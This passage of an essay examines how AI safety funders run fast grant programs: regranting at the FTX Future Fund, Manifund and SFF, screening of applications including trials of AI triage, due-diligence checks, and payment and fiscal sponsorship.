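In 2022, the Future Fund ran the largest test of regranting for projects like these. The fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and set aside over $100 million for the trial. It began with 21 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The budgets expired after about six months, which gave regrantors a reason to use them, and the fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good the grants seemed.

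Regrantors did nearly all the work. They had to find projects, talk to grantees and vouch for quality. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* explained at launch that staff would screen recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest, and fit with the foundation's charitable purpose and tax status. Staff were also less likely to approve money for organizations that other funders in the field already supported.

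*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 168 regrants worth about $31 million by mid-June. Future Fund staff usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity full time. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, and the student turned down a law firm's offer that was about to expire.

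Most of the regrants were small, but a few large ones made up most of the money. The 11 grants of $500,000 or more came to about $23 million, nearly three-quarters of the total, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, but others had used up their budgets and received more money.

The staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors funded. They also thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. So regrantors seem to have helped mainly by finding projects, and less by seeing merit that the staff would have missed. The other 20%, about $6 million, depended on the regrantor's judgement and could include either the worst mistakes or the best discoveries. Beckstead and colleagues were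 judging their own program after a few months, which was too early to know which.

They compared regranting with an open call that drew over 1,700 applications and funded 69. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar. That figure seems to leave out the regrantors' own hours, so some of the saving was work shifted from staff to regrantors.

The fund planned to review the trial after October. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grant commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The bankruptcy estate then sought to recover money that FTX had already given away, and Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed EA Funds, agreed to return about $27 million. Someone who had left a job because of a quick approval could now lose the unpaid part of the grant and worry about having to repay the part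 they had spent.

More than 100 people had been able to approve grants, but all the money came from one source. Applicants to today's programs face a milder version of this problem. Tallinn's donations paid for every Speculation Grant until at least early 2025, so if he had withdrawn, 40 routes to funding would have closed at once. Before resigning from a position, a grantee who depends on one of these programs should find out who funds it and how much of the grant they will have received by then.

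### What one person can see

The best argument for letting one person decide is that they may know things an application can't show. In 2023 Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for the desk and model access he needed for his research. Becker gave him $7,200 for five weeks of work so that Long wouldn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long could have got this money through an application form only if he had thought to apply for five weeks' pay.

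The previous section's model shows roughly how much such knowledge helps. Suppose a regrantor knows 30 possible grantees well enough to judge them with a reliability of 0.8, while a stranger reading an application manages 0.3. The regrantor's favorite will on average be 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical project. The average is 1.6 if one stranger picks the best of 300 applications, and 2.2 if three strangers score the same applications and average their scores. Knowing people well can therefore make up for a small pool, but it doesn't beat having a few strangers choose from a large one.

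Whether regranting works depends heavily on how much the regrantors' circles overlap. If ten regrantors each knew a different 30 people, regranting would be the better option, because together they would know all 300 well. If all ten knew the same 30, they would add little to what one of them could do.

Manifund makes a related argument, that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone with a small budget can spend it on the two or three best opportunities they know, while a professional with $50 million must also fund many weaker ones. This is convincing when the professional has never heard of the regrantor's top choices, as seems to have been common at the Future Fund. But a professional who has already seen and rejected them may have had good reason to.

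Regrants can also go to organizations that are already well known. Manifund says good regrants are often local, small and fast, and it is less interested in organizations that have raised over $1 million. In its 2025 cycle, 146 grants averaged under $14,000, but eight projects received $1.1 million of the $2 million. One was Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind Lightcone Commons. Four regrantors gave it $135,000 in total, in the same cycle in which SFF recommended $1.3 million for it. One of the four, Lauren Mangla, wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual sources. That is a fair reason to support it, but the regrantors were funding an organization that was already well known, not discovering a new one.

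When several people can each approve a grant, an applicant whom the first one misjudges can still get funding from another. But this lets the most optimistic person decide, which is the unilateralist's curse described in the previous section, so the arrangement suits small projects that can't do much harm.

### Money inside a social circle

The usual objection to giving individuals grant budgets is that they will fund their friends. Manifund partly intends this. It wants regrantors to use their own networks, and it was more enthusiastic about Evan Hubinger, an earlier regrantor, funding people he mentored through the training program MATS than about him funding MATS itself. A mentor knows better than any outside reviewer whether a student can do research, but also wants the student to succeed and may share the credit.

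Funders and grantees can become even more closely connected when grantees become grantors. Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, started out as its grantees. It presents this as a sign that regranting finds good people, and it may well be. It also means that a regrantor's choices in 2023 can influence who hands out money in 2025.

Different programs also draw on many of the same people. Five of the nine evaluators SFF named for its 2025 round are also on its public list of Speculators. Of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators, five are on that list, one was a Manifund regrantor in 2025, and one runs the Transformative AI Fund. When grantmaking.ai, a newer program, gave away $1 million in 2026, its first three reviewers were all Manifund regrantors. An applicant rejected by four programs may therefore have received fewer than four independent judgments.

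Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge a project often have a connection to it. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave evaluators who know little about the work and would remove the main advantage of regranting.

Most of the programs handle conflicts of interest through disclosure or recusal. In the S-process, evaluators declare their conflicts and can't direct money to the organizations involved, although other evaluators still can. On Manifund, regrantors often disclose their connections in public comments. Mangla noted that she worked at an organization that was collaborating with Lightcone, and Thomas Larsen included a conflict-of-interest note when he gave $10,000.

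Recusal is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. Disclosure works only if someone reads it and can act on it. Once the money has gone out, a critical comment may embarrass the regrantor, but it won't change the grant. A simple improvement would be to require a second regrantor, from a different organization, to approve any grant where the first has a close personal or financial connection. Two people can settle that by message in a day, and other grants would move as fast as before.

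Mowshowitz worries that handing out money could distort how he and other evaluators see the world, because people who want funding have a reason to flatter them or hold back criticism. He says this hasn't happened to him at SFF. He may be right, but it's hard for people to judge how much they are being flattered.

### Supervision after the yes

The programs differ in what they check and when.

| Program | Budget one person controls | Check before payment | Consequence afterwards |
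|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors | $100,000 or more in 2025 | Manifund approves the project | public reasons; top-ups for good grants |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | over $30 million raised in total | none published | donors can stop giving |
| Speculation Grants | typically $400,000 | SFF arranges the grant | the round's rating raises or cuts the budget |
| Direct grantors | set by the funder | the funder's choice, from full review to none | the round repays grants it agrees with |
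| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $100,000 to a few million | staff screened for harm and conflicts | pay and new budgets for good grants |

SFF (2026) says it generally doesn't track grantees after a grant and leaves any reporting to whoever pays out the money. A Speculator's budget can therefore grow or shrink without anyone having checked whether the project worked. The evaluators rate the grant a few months after it was made, often before there are results.

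Supporters of regranting usually answer the worry about supervision by pointing out that budgets depend on past performance. That is better than giving everyone the same amount forever, but in practice performance mostly means the approval of later evaluators. A Speculator who wants a larger budget therefore has an incentive to fund what those evaluators will like. If the evaluators share a blind spot, budgets will grow for Speculators who also have it and shrink for those who see past it. SFF acknowledges that Speculators are free to make grants the round is unlikely to value, but doing so shrinks their budgets.

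A track record of a few grants also mostly reflects luck. Suppose one grantor's projects succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%, a large difference in skill. After eight grants each, there is a 28% chance that the better grantor has no more successes than the worse one. A funder that doubles or halves budgets after one round will often reward the wrong person. It would do better to adjust budgets gradually and hold back part of each adjustment for a year or two, until some projects have produced something.

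If a regrantor publishes what they expect a project to achieve and how confident they are, others can later compare that with the outcome. Public reasons can also help the grantee. Manifund thinks that early public comments from two regrantors probably helped Timaeus, one of its first grantees, raise money from SFF. SFF could read why people with relevant knowledge had said yes, so it didn't have to repeat their careful thinking.

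Supervisors also have to deal with grantors who do nothing. More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors were inactive after months with a budget. An applicant who approaches one of them may wait, hear nothing, and assume they were rejected. It helps to set an expiry date on the budget and to choose people with time to spare. Manifund's regrantors had spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million for the 2025 cycle by mid-2026.

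### Applicants who know no grantor

Someone starting out in Nairobi or Warsaw may not know anyone with a grantmaking budget. At SFF, this can keep them out of the slow process as well as the fast one, because Speculators act as a filter for both. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. An evaluator can bring in an application without one, but an unknown applicant can't count on that. If no Speculator is interested, the applicant gets no feedback.

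The obvious remedy is to publish who has a budget. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) announced on his widely read blog that he had $200,000 to give away and invited applications. SFF's public list names 18 of its roughly 40 Speculators, but only six of the 18 give an email address. The Future Fund kept its list private. Publicity has drawbacks for grantors, who may receive hundreds of pitches and start to wonder whether new acquaintances are being friendly to get a grant. Applicants can also study a known grantor's opinions and write what that person wants to read.

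A shared pool of applications avoids some of this, because the applicant doesn't have to approach anyone. Any regrantor can browse the proposals on Manifund. On Lightcone Commons, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see applications by default. The platform has also dropped the rule that a project needs an early grant to compete on equal terms.

A visible proposal may still go unread, because a regrantor with five hours a month and hundreds of proposals will start with the names they recognize. A program that wants to reach strangers could ask each grantor to read ten randomly assigned applications a month from people they don't know. At 15 minutes each, that would take two and a half hours, half the time Manifund asks for.

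## Sorting hundreds of applications in days

A regrantor can ignore most of the proposals on a website, but a program that promises every applicant an answer also has to read applications from people it doesn't know. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects seeking money, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and had three reviewers. Manifund, which handled the payments, gave 13 July as the deadline for priority review and 28 July, 15 days later, as the date for final decisions.

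### The application form

An applicant can write perhaps 300 to 500 words in 15 minutes. That is enough to describe the project and the people, say how much money they need and by when, and link to earlier work. A reader can usually tell from this whether the project is in scope and whether the applicant has done anything similar before.

A short form can't show how the applicant responds to an objection, whether the budget is realistic, or whether two co-founders agree on who does what. It also puts unusual projects at a disadvantage. EA Grants, an early program for small and speculative projects, decided that multi-page proposals would be too much work for applicants and evaluators. The *effective altruism grants project update* acknowledges that projects that are hard to describe briefly suffered as a result. The organizers tried to compensate by asking for more information when they couldn't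 judge an application from the form.

It makes sense to start with a 15-minute form and ask only the best applicants for more, because most will fail for reasons that a reader can see in the short form. The later questions can cover what fits in a 45-minute form like the one BlueDot Impact uses for its larger grants, such as a budget, a timetable and an answer to the most obvious criticism. If all 581 applicants spend 15 minutes on the first form and the best 91 then spend two hours on further questions, the total is about 330 hours, compared with about 1,300 if everyone answered everything at the start. Waiting for the second set of answers delays decisions, but a funder can limit the delay by giving applicants three days to reply.

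*Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of a fellowship that pays one person for a year. If 300 people each spend a day applying, they use up more research time than the fellowship supports. With a 15-minute form, they would spend 75 hours in total, or about two working weeks.

Shorter forms also bring in more applications. If applicants value their time at $50 an hour, a 20-hour form costs them $1,000, so applying for $30,000 is worthwhile only with at least a 3% chance of success. A 15-minute form costs $12.50, so a chance of one in 2,400 is enough. People don't calculate like this, and a grant that pays for work is worth less to the applicant than its face value, but a shorter form clearly still makes long-shot applications more worthwhile. The unexpectedly large number of applications to Fast Grants is consistent with this.

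A funder can lengthen its form to get fewer applications, but it can't choose which applicants this deters. Some have no chance of a grant. Others have a full-time job and no free weekend, or don't know how to write a theory of change.

Lightcone Commons's form is more forgiving because applicants can structure most of their answers as they like. They can also revise the application later, so an evaluator may have judged a plan the applicant has since dropped. Evaluators therefore need some way to see what has changed.

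The form also has to collect whatever the funder will need at the end. One first-time funder, giving away about $5,700 in language model credits, used a Google form with its default settings and so had no email addresses for the first 33 of 85 applicants.

### From 581 applications to 33 grants

According to Manifund, the grantmaking.ai round screened out 143 of its 581 applications, about a quarter. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the remaining 438, about a fifth, and 33 of those 91, just over a third, received grants. Dividing the $1 million by 33 gives the average grant of $30,303. The 581 applications may have come from fewer people, since the organizers let applicants submit more than one.

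**Eligibility** rules save the most time when people see them before they start writing. Lightcone Commons, for example, warns on its website that it is close to impossible to send money to Russia or India. The grantmaking.ai round didn't require a legal entity, so it had fewer formal grounds for rejecting applicants than most funders have.

A funder can also limit how many applications it accepts. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, caps the number that each university may submit to some calls. This moves the sorting to the universities, which may be less experienced at it. It would work badly in AI safety, because many applicants have no institution to select them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations, has no deadline but may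 stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. This limits the staff's workload but favors people who hear about the call early.

The first reading takes the most time. In the table below, the first two rows use figures from the round, and the rest are guesses.

| Step | Applications | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check eligibility | 581 | 2 | 19 |
| First reading | 438 | 8 | 58 |
| Second person reads the first reader's refusals | 300 | 8 | 40 |
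| Close reading by someone who knows the topic | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Calls | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | | | 192 |

For three people, that comes to 64 hours each, or a little over four hours a day for 15 days, weekends included. That is manageable, but not alongside a full-time job, and the grantmaking.ai reviewers all had other work. Ryan Kidd runs the training program MATS, Gavin Leech co-founded the research firm Arb Research, and Marcus Abramovitch is a trader who also leads the Falcon Fund. Reading applications as they arrive helps a great deal, because only the late ones are then left for the 15 days.

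A second reader is more useful for checking refusals than promising applications, because a weak application that gets through takes someone 20 minutes of close reading, while nobody looks again at a good one that was refused. If each reader wrongly refuses one good application in five, and their mistakes are independent, requiring two refusals cuts the loss to one in 25. Reviewers' scores are noisy enough that a single reader should rarely decide a refusal that isn't obvious.

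A small team has more trouble matching each application to someone competent to judge it, because three people can't cover the whole field. The grantmaking.ai reviewers could tell applicants in advance something about what they wanted to fund. Leech, for example, wanted critiques, evaluations of AI models and "weird maybe-cool ideas". The organizers also made most applications public, invited anyone to comment, and set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to give away. A commenter who has worked with the applicant or tried the same method can supply knowledge the reviewers lack. But later readers may simply follow the first comment. The organizers considered hiding the reviewers' scores from each other for this reason but decided against it for this round.

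**A call or a reference** helps mainly when the reviewer still has a specific doubt. A 20-minute call can settle whether an applicant has thought about the obvious objection, and a former supervisor can say whether the applicant finishes things. Calls take days to arrange, so a team with 15 days should offer times as soon as it finishes the first reading, rather than after it has read everything.

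Refusing an application early takes the funder no extra work and helps the applicant. Someone who hears on day 2 instead of day 15 gains 13 days to try elsewhere, worth about $4,300 to the researcher with the $10,000 monthly stipend. Funders often hold all refusals until the end, which makes sense only for applications that might still be funded, not for those that have failed an eligibility check.

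The last cut, from 91 projects to 33, was at least partly due to limited money. If the other 58 had needed the same average grant as the 33 winners, funding them would have taken another $1.76 million. More reading could have changed which 33 won, but the quickest way to help the rest was to find them another funder. Lightcone Commons takes in applications from grantmaking.ai, and its first round stayed open until 23 August, so it could consider those 58 without the applicants writing anything new. A funder that rejects an endorsed project should tell the applicant about the endorsement, which they can show to the next funder.

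The round seems to have kept roughly to its dates. Manifund records that the round closed in July and distributed the full $1 million, and the organizers published a retrospective on 14 August. This is good evidence that a small team can get through 581 applications in weeks. Some applicants may still have been waiting for an answer after 28 July, since a round can close to new applications before the last decisions go out.

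The team had hoped to continue at about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In August it said its plans would take time to finalize, and by 1 November it had not announced a second round. Three busy people would probably find it harder to repeat such a fortnight every month than to do it once.

### Tests of AI screening

Several funders outside AI safety have tested whether AI can do some of this reading. Across these tests, AI did better at narrow tasks than at judging quality.

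MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs, worked with Harvard Business School and two other universities on a screening system based on GPT-4. They gave it to reviewers whose experience ranged from none to extensive. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* reports that the system was most reliable at checking basic eligibility, such as whether a proposal contained the required parts or matched the funder's region. Inexperienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with its help, while experienced ones used it selectively. It didn't noticeably speed up the review of each application. The paper gives no sample sizes, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. But newer models may well not save time either, because a reviewer who reads both the application and the AI's assessment has more to read.

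Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a more ambitious trial. The lab receives over 70 letters of interest a year and cuts them to about 15 before consulting specialists. In the trial, AI agents wrote a literature review and other background analyses for each proposal. A final agent then compared proposals two at a time and picked the stronger, making more than a thousand comparisons, or nearly 30 per proposal if there were 70 proposals.

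The lab turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. After each match the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, and the number depends on how surprising the result was. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In a common version, the winner gains 32 points times the difference between 1 and its expected score. A proposal that beats one with the same rating gains 16 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 200 points lower gains about 8. Comparing pairs avoids the problem that one reader may give a 7 to a proposal that another would give a 5.

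The AI ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first review. At the AI's cost per proposal, ranking 581 applications would cost about $1,700. In a test on more than 200 applications from four earlier years, the AI was as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at picking the proposals the lab eventually funded.

The result is strong in one respect, because the benchmark favored the generalists. They had helped choose the short lists, so a proposal they disliked was unlikely ever to get funding. But agreement with past decisions doesn't show that those decisions were right. AI agents searching the literature on an old proposal might also have found a paper or announcement from the funded project, which would have revealed the outcome. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say whether it prevented this. The lab's second test is less exposed to this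 problem, because the lab ran the AI alongside a live round and showed the reports to the decision makers before they settled the short list. The reports raised points about borderline proposals that the reviewers had missed, and they helped staff find suitable specialists and prepare interview questions. For a small team that struggles with matching, this help may be more useful than the ranking.

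The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI in real decisions about biomedical grants. It trained three algorithms on past applications to flag proposals with little chance of success. In the round covered by Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two people checked those and reinstated 46. The other 76 were rejected, and the remaining 638 proposals went to specialists, who chose 34.

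Human reviewers overturned 38% of the system's flags, far too many for it to reject proposals alone. If the 46 rescued proposals did as well as the rest of the 638, two or three of them won grants. The screening also saved only a modest amount of work, shrinking the specialists' pile by 11%. A system trained on past winners is also a poor fit for a funder of new projects, because it will tend to mark down proposals unlike those the funder supported before.

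*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six openly available models with human experts on 2,267 British research applications. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, nearly as high as the weak correlation of 0.24 between reviewers. Its scores correlated at only 0.14 with those of final panel members, compared with 0.38 among the panelists themselves. Yusuf suggests using such scores to find the weakest proposals or to replace one of several reviewers, but not to replace the panel.

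The test used small models, and much stronger ones were available by the time it appeared. Those have some room to do better. If reviewers correlate at 0.24 with each other, a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with any one of them at about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. But even a perfect score on this test would only reproduce the reviewers' shared opinion, including their shared mistakes.

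### A call that let AI refuse alone

In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the research network CRANE had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them. Academics objected strongly, and ten days later CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The network then had to spend whatever time the AI had saved on a second review, and applicants who had passed the first one had to wait too.

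UKRI, which supports CRANE, had announced a more careful plan earlier that month. It wants to halve its processing times by 2031, and will start by running AI on past applications and comparing the results with the decisions people made. It is separately testing whether its own staff can reject weak applications before outside experts see them. A small funder that has kept its old applications and decisions can do the same AI comparison in a weekend.

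Having a person look at every application before refusing it is cheap. At two minutes each, 581 applications take 19 hours, which at $100 an hour costs about $1,900, or 0.2% of a $1 million round. Before that person starts, AI can check for missing sections, group applications by topic and suggest who could judge them. It can also rank the applications so that the likely winners are read first and get their answers first.

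### Applications written with AI

A clear, well-organized proposal used to be some evidence that the applicant could think clearly about the project. Now anyone can produce one in a few minutes, so reviewers have to rely more on evidence that is harder to generate, such as earlier work, references and a conversation. UKRI plans to use interviews for its higher-risk awards. An interview may be excessive for a grant of a few thousand dollars, but a link to something the applicant has built provides much the same evidence.

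AI also makes it easier to apply to many funders. Salmon notes that people partly blame it for rising application numbers in the UK, but that tighter research budgets have also contributed. But ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, received about as many applications in 2025 (654) as in 2021 (656), before chatbots were in wide use. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that a few of the applicants seemed to be suffering from "LLM psychosis", a loose term for delusions that people develop in long conversations with chatbots.

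Coefficient Giving automatically removes submissions to Project Tailwind that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear AI-generated, according to Manifund. This is the clearest public use of AI screening among AI safety funders in 2026. AI is good at checking whether a submission is on topic, but removing those that appear AI-generated is riskier, because many serious applicants use AI to improve their English or to learn what funders expect. At least one developer offers a tool that critiques draft applications to effective altruism funds, aimed especially at first-time applicants from poorer countries.

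Suppose 100 of 581 submissions are machine-written junk, and a filter removes 90% of the junk but also 5% of the genuine applications. It would discard 90 junk applications and 24 genuine ones, so about one in five discarded applications would deserve a reading. Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000, so each wrongly discarded application could deny a good project at least that much. Someone could skim all 114 discarded submissions in under four hours.

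The grantmaking.ai team expected that AI agents could sort applications and gather background on them within a year or two. For its own round, it relied on three named people to review and endorse projects. Most other funders in the field say little about how they use AI, so applicants generally can't tell whether a person read their rejected proposals. Funders could disclose this in one sentence on the application form.

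### Good projects lost on the way

Funders reject some good projects because nobody on their team can tell that the projects are good. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, on the 2021 round, told unsuccessful applicants that it had found no one qualified to evaluate some of their projects. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten funded 42 projects, about one in 16 applications. It gave a similar reason for refusing some "great ideas", and refused others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money.

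A funder can spot this problem during the round, when an application passes from reader to reader without a score, or when several are still undecided the day before the deadline and then all get rejected. Afterwards, the rejections cluster in subjects that none of the reviewers works on. An hour of a specialist's time would often solve the problem. When no specialist is available, it is more honest to tell applicants that the team couldn't judge the project, because applicants who think their idea was bad may give it up.

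A project can also be hard to judge because it is at an early stage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a small language with one who proposes the same for English. The English project already has data, measures and early results, so a panel will reasonably find it more feasible. If panels keep choosing projects on that basis, the small language will stay unstudied because it lacks earlier research. The same can happen to a new approach in AI safety that competes with the tenth project in an established one. A small grant to produce the first results is a better response than a longer form, because the applicant doesn't have the additional evidence the form would require.

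A preference for familiar people is harder to notice, because it is often based on real knowledge of them. Richardson recounts that Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors who gave Timaeus its first $143,200, had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland. A stranger with an equally good plan would have had to make the case in a written application, to reviewers with eight minutes to read it.

To check for this, a team can mark which applicants the reviewers know and compare success rates at each step. Suppose reviewers know 60 of the 438 applicants who pass the eligibility check. If 15 of those 60 win grants and 18 of the other 378 do, the success rates are 25% and about 5%. Known applicants may be better, which could explain the gap. But if most of the gap appears at the first reading, when readers spend the least time, they are probably relying on names. The team could then hide the names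 on 50 applications and see whether the gap shrinks.

It is even easier to test whether readers favor fluent writing. A funder can have an AI model rewrite ten clumsy applications without adding content, then give the original and rewritten versions to different readers. If the rewritten versions score clearly higher on average, the readers are favoring fluent writing.

The team should also reread some of the applications that the first check removed. If it rereads 30 of 143 at random and finds none that should have gone through, the 143 could still include about a dozen good ones. If it finds three, it should reread the rest before sending the refusals.

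## Checking grantees and sending the money

Paperwork, checks and a bank transfer follow the decision, and together they can take longer than the decision did. Coefficient Giving's median for these steps is 22 days for individuals. If a program that decides in five days took that long, its grantees would have their money on day 27. By then, the researcher who needs $10,000 a month would have covered about $8,900 of salary. Starting the checks a week earlier could save seven of those 27 days, while cutting the decision from five days to three would save two.

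A grant can still fall through after it has been recommended. In 2024 SFF warned that some recommended grants might not happen if Jaan Tallinn found them too difficult or time-consuming to finalize. For applicants who have to leave a job, it is therefore safer to wait for a signed agreement, or better still the first payment.

### Checks that every grant needs

A $3,000 grant needs most of the same checks as a $300,000 one, because sanctions and charity law apply to both. A funder in a hurry still has to do these checks, but it can start most of them before deciding whether to make the grant.

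| Check | What the funder has to find out | Earliest sensible start |
|---|---|---|
| Country and legal form | whether it can send money there, and to this kind of recipient | application form |
| Charitable purpose | whether a charity may pay for the work | first reading |
| Conflicts of interest | who is too close to the applicant to decide | when assigning an evaluator |
| Use of funds | what the money buys and whether the budget adds up | evaluation |
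| Conduct | how the applicant has treated colleagues and money | shortlist |
| Identity and sanctions | whether the applicant is who they say they are, and whether the law allows payment | shortlist |
| Bank and tax details | where the money should go | after the yes |

Country limits can rule out a grant before anyone reads the plan. BlueDot Impact can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, Russia and India. India isn't under broad sanctions, so a funder that checked only sanctions lists would miss the restriction there. The limit depends on where the money goes, so an Indian researcher with a bank account in Berlin may still be eligible. BlueDot invites people who are unsure to ask before they apply.

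The recipient's legal form can also determine which funders are able to pay it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend money to charities in any country that the US doesn't consider an adversary. It normally limits its recommendations for companies to the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and may ask companies elsewhere for stricter commitments to open-source development. A founder who hasn't registered anything yet would benefit from reading these rules before choosing between a company and a charity.

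Charitable purpose is mostly a concern for policy projects. BlueDot's Rapid Grants can't pay for party-political donations or campaigning, or for anything unlawful in the UK or where the grantee works. A report on how governments could regulate large AI models would normally pass, but leaflets for a candidate who promises to regulate them would not.

A grantee's conduct is the hardest thing to check quickly, because AI safety has no shared place to report or look up serious complaints. Nathan Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) that the field may be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. He would like someone to set up a reporting body but doesn't know how it could avoid discouraging people from speaking or acting. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, replied by proposing an "AI safety court"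 that would settle allegations for many groups at once.

Until something like that exists, each funder has to ask around. Two short calls with former colleagues can establish whether the applicant finished the work, handled money properly and is someone they would work with again. But colleagues can also pass on gossip. If one unhappy colleague talks to five funders, all five may reject the applicant over the same unverified complaint, so a funder should put any serious allegation to the applicant before acting on it. Getting the applicant's response usually takes a day or two.

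Checking everyone on the shortlist before the final decisions is a reasonable compromise. Checking every applicant would waste staff time and mean collecting passports from people who will never get a grant. If a funder shortlists 30 people, funds 20 and spends half an hour on each check, checking the shortlist takes 15 hours, compared with 10 if it waits for the decisions. If starting early shortens each grantee's wait by ten days, the five extra hours save the 20 grantees a combined 200 days.

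### How the money is sent

| Program | What happens after the yes | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | grantee submits a claim, BlueDot completes any checks and pays once | given in the acceptance email |
| Manifund regrants | Manifund approves the project and pays from money it has already raised | under a week when needed |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | funder's review, staff checklist or no review, as the funder chooses | as soon as possible when there is no review |
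| Lightcone Commons, rounds | each funder pays, or Lightcone pays for it | within two months |
| SFF Speculation Grants | SFF's donor-advised fund pays charities; its administrator usually handles companies | mostly within a month of approval |

At BlueDot, the wait depends partly on how quickly the grantee submits the claim. Taking a week to submit it more than doubles a five-day wait. Transfer fees and exchange costs can reduce the amount that arrives, so grantees outside the UK should budget for them.

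Manifund is quick partly because the donors' money is already in its account when a regrantor makes an offer. A funder that has to ask a donor for each grant must also wait for the donor to reply. Manifund suggests using its quick grants for computing and travel costs, where a few days can matter. It asks large donors for an extra 5% toward its running costs.

The three levels of review for direct grants on Lightcone Commons suit different risks. A funder can reasonably send $2,000 without review to someone they have worked with for years, but a checklist run by staff is a better default for strangers. A project that could do harm needs the funder's own review, because the checklist covers the bank account but not the research. Lightcone can still refuse to send any grant through its own charity or company.

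After a round, funders on the platform promise to send the money within two months. Lightcone bars any funder that misses this deadline from all future rounds and tries to find a replacement for the affected projects. The ban is a much weaker penalty for a donor who planned to take part only once than for a funder that wants to return. If the funders had settled the first round on the planned date of 23 October, someone who applied on the last day could have waited 122 days for the money, until 23 December, without any funder breaking the rule.

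Funders can leave the payments and final checks to Lightcone. Since they pay its 3% platform fee either way, they have a good reason to use its team, which handles many payments. A donor who makes only three grants a year would probably have to work out the rules for an overseas grantee from scratch.

### What a fiscal sponsor saves and costs

A new project can use a fiscal sponsor instead of registering a charity, which can take months. The sponsor already has a bank account, financial records that funders can inspect, and usually a way to pay salaries. SFF names a receiving charity for each project in its published recommendations. In 2024, for example, it recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, with a separate organization, Epistea, as the recipient.

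A sponsor charging the usual fee of 5 to 15% would take $3,000 to $9,000 of the researcher's $60,000, or about 9 to 27 days of salary. According to Manifund, Foresight Institute caps overhead at 10%. If Foresight counts the fee as overhead, a researcher whose sponsor charges 15% has to find another $3,000.

A sponsor also adds a step, because the funder checks and pays the sponsor, which then checks and pays the project. An applicant can get most of the sponsor's part done early by signing with the sponsor before applying, as SFF requires of individuals. Applicants may want to ask how long the sponsor takes to release money after receiving it and who has to approve expenses.

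A fiscal sponsor is rarely worth the trouble for a one-off grant of a few thousand dollars to an individual if the funder can pay people directly, as BlueDot does. It makes more sense for a project that expects several grants or wants to employ someone. Some funders pay only institutions. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, which the AI training company Mercor announced in September 2026 with $5 million, pays universities, nonprofit research organizations and certain companies, but not individual researchers. A researcher with a fiscal sponsor should ask whether the sponsor qualifies.

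### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 dispute

In 2026, SFF's administrator objected to some grants after the evaluators had started work. By then, SFF had already approved millions of dollars through its fast route.

The administrator, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), considers itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps make. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says SFC is most likely to decline a grant when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. According to Manifund, SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

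Some evaluators found the new limits hard to work with. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, written during the round, one of them complains that confusing eligibility policies, some meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects, wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain. Another evaluator replied that SFF had suggested waiting to write about the matter until it had a final policy in September.

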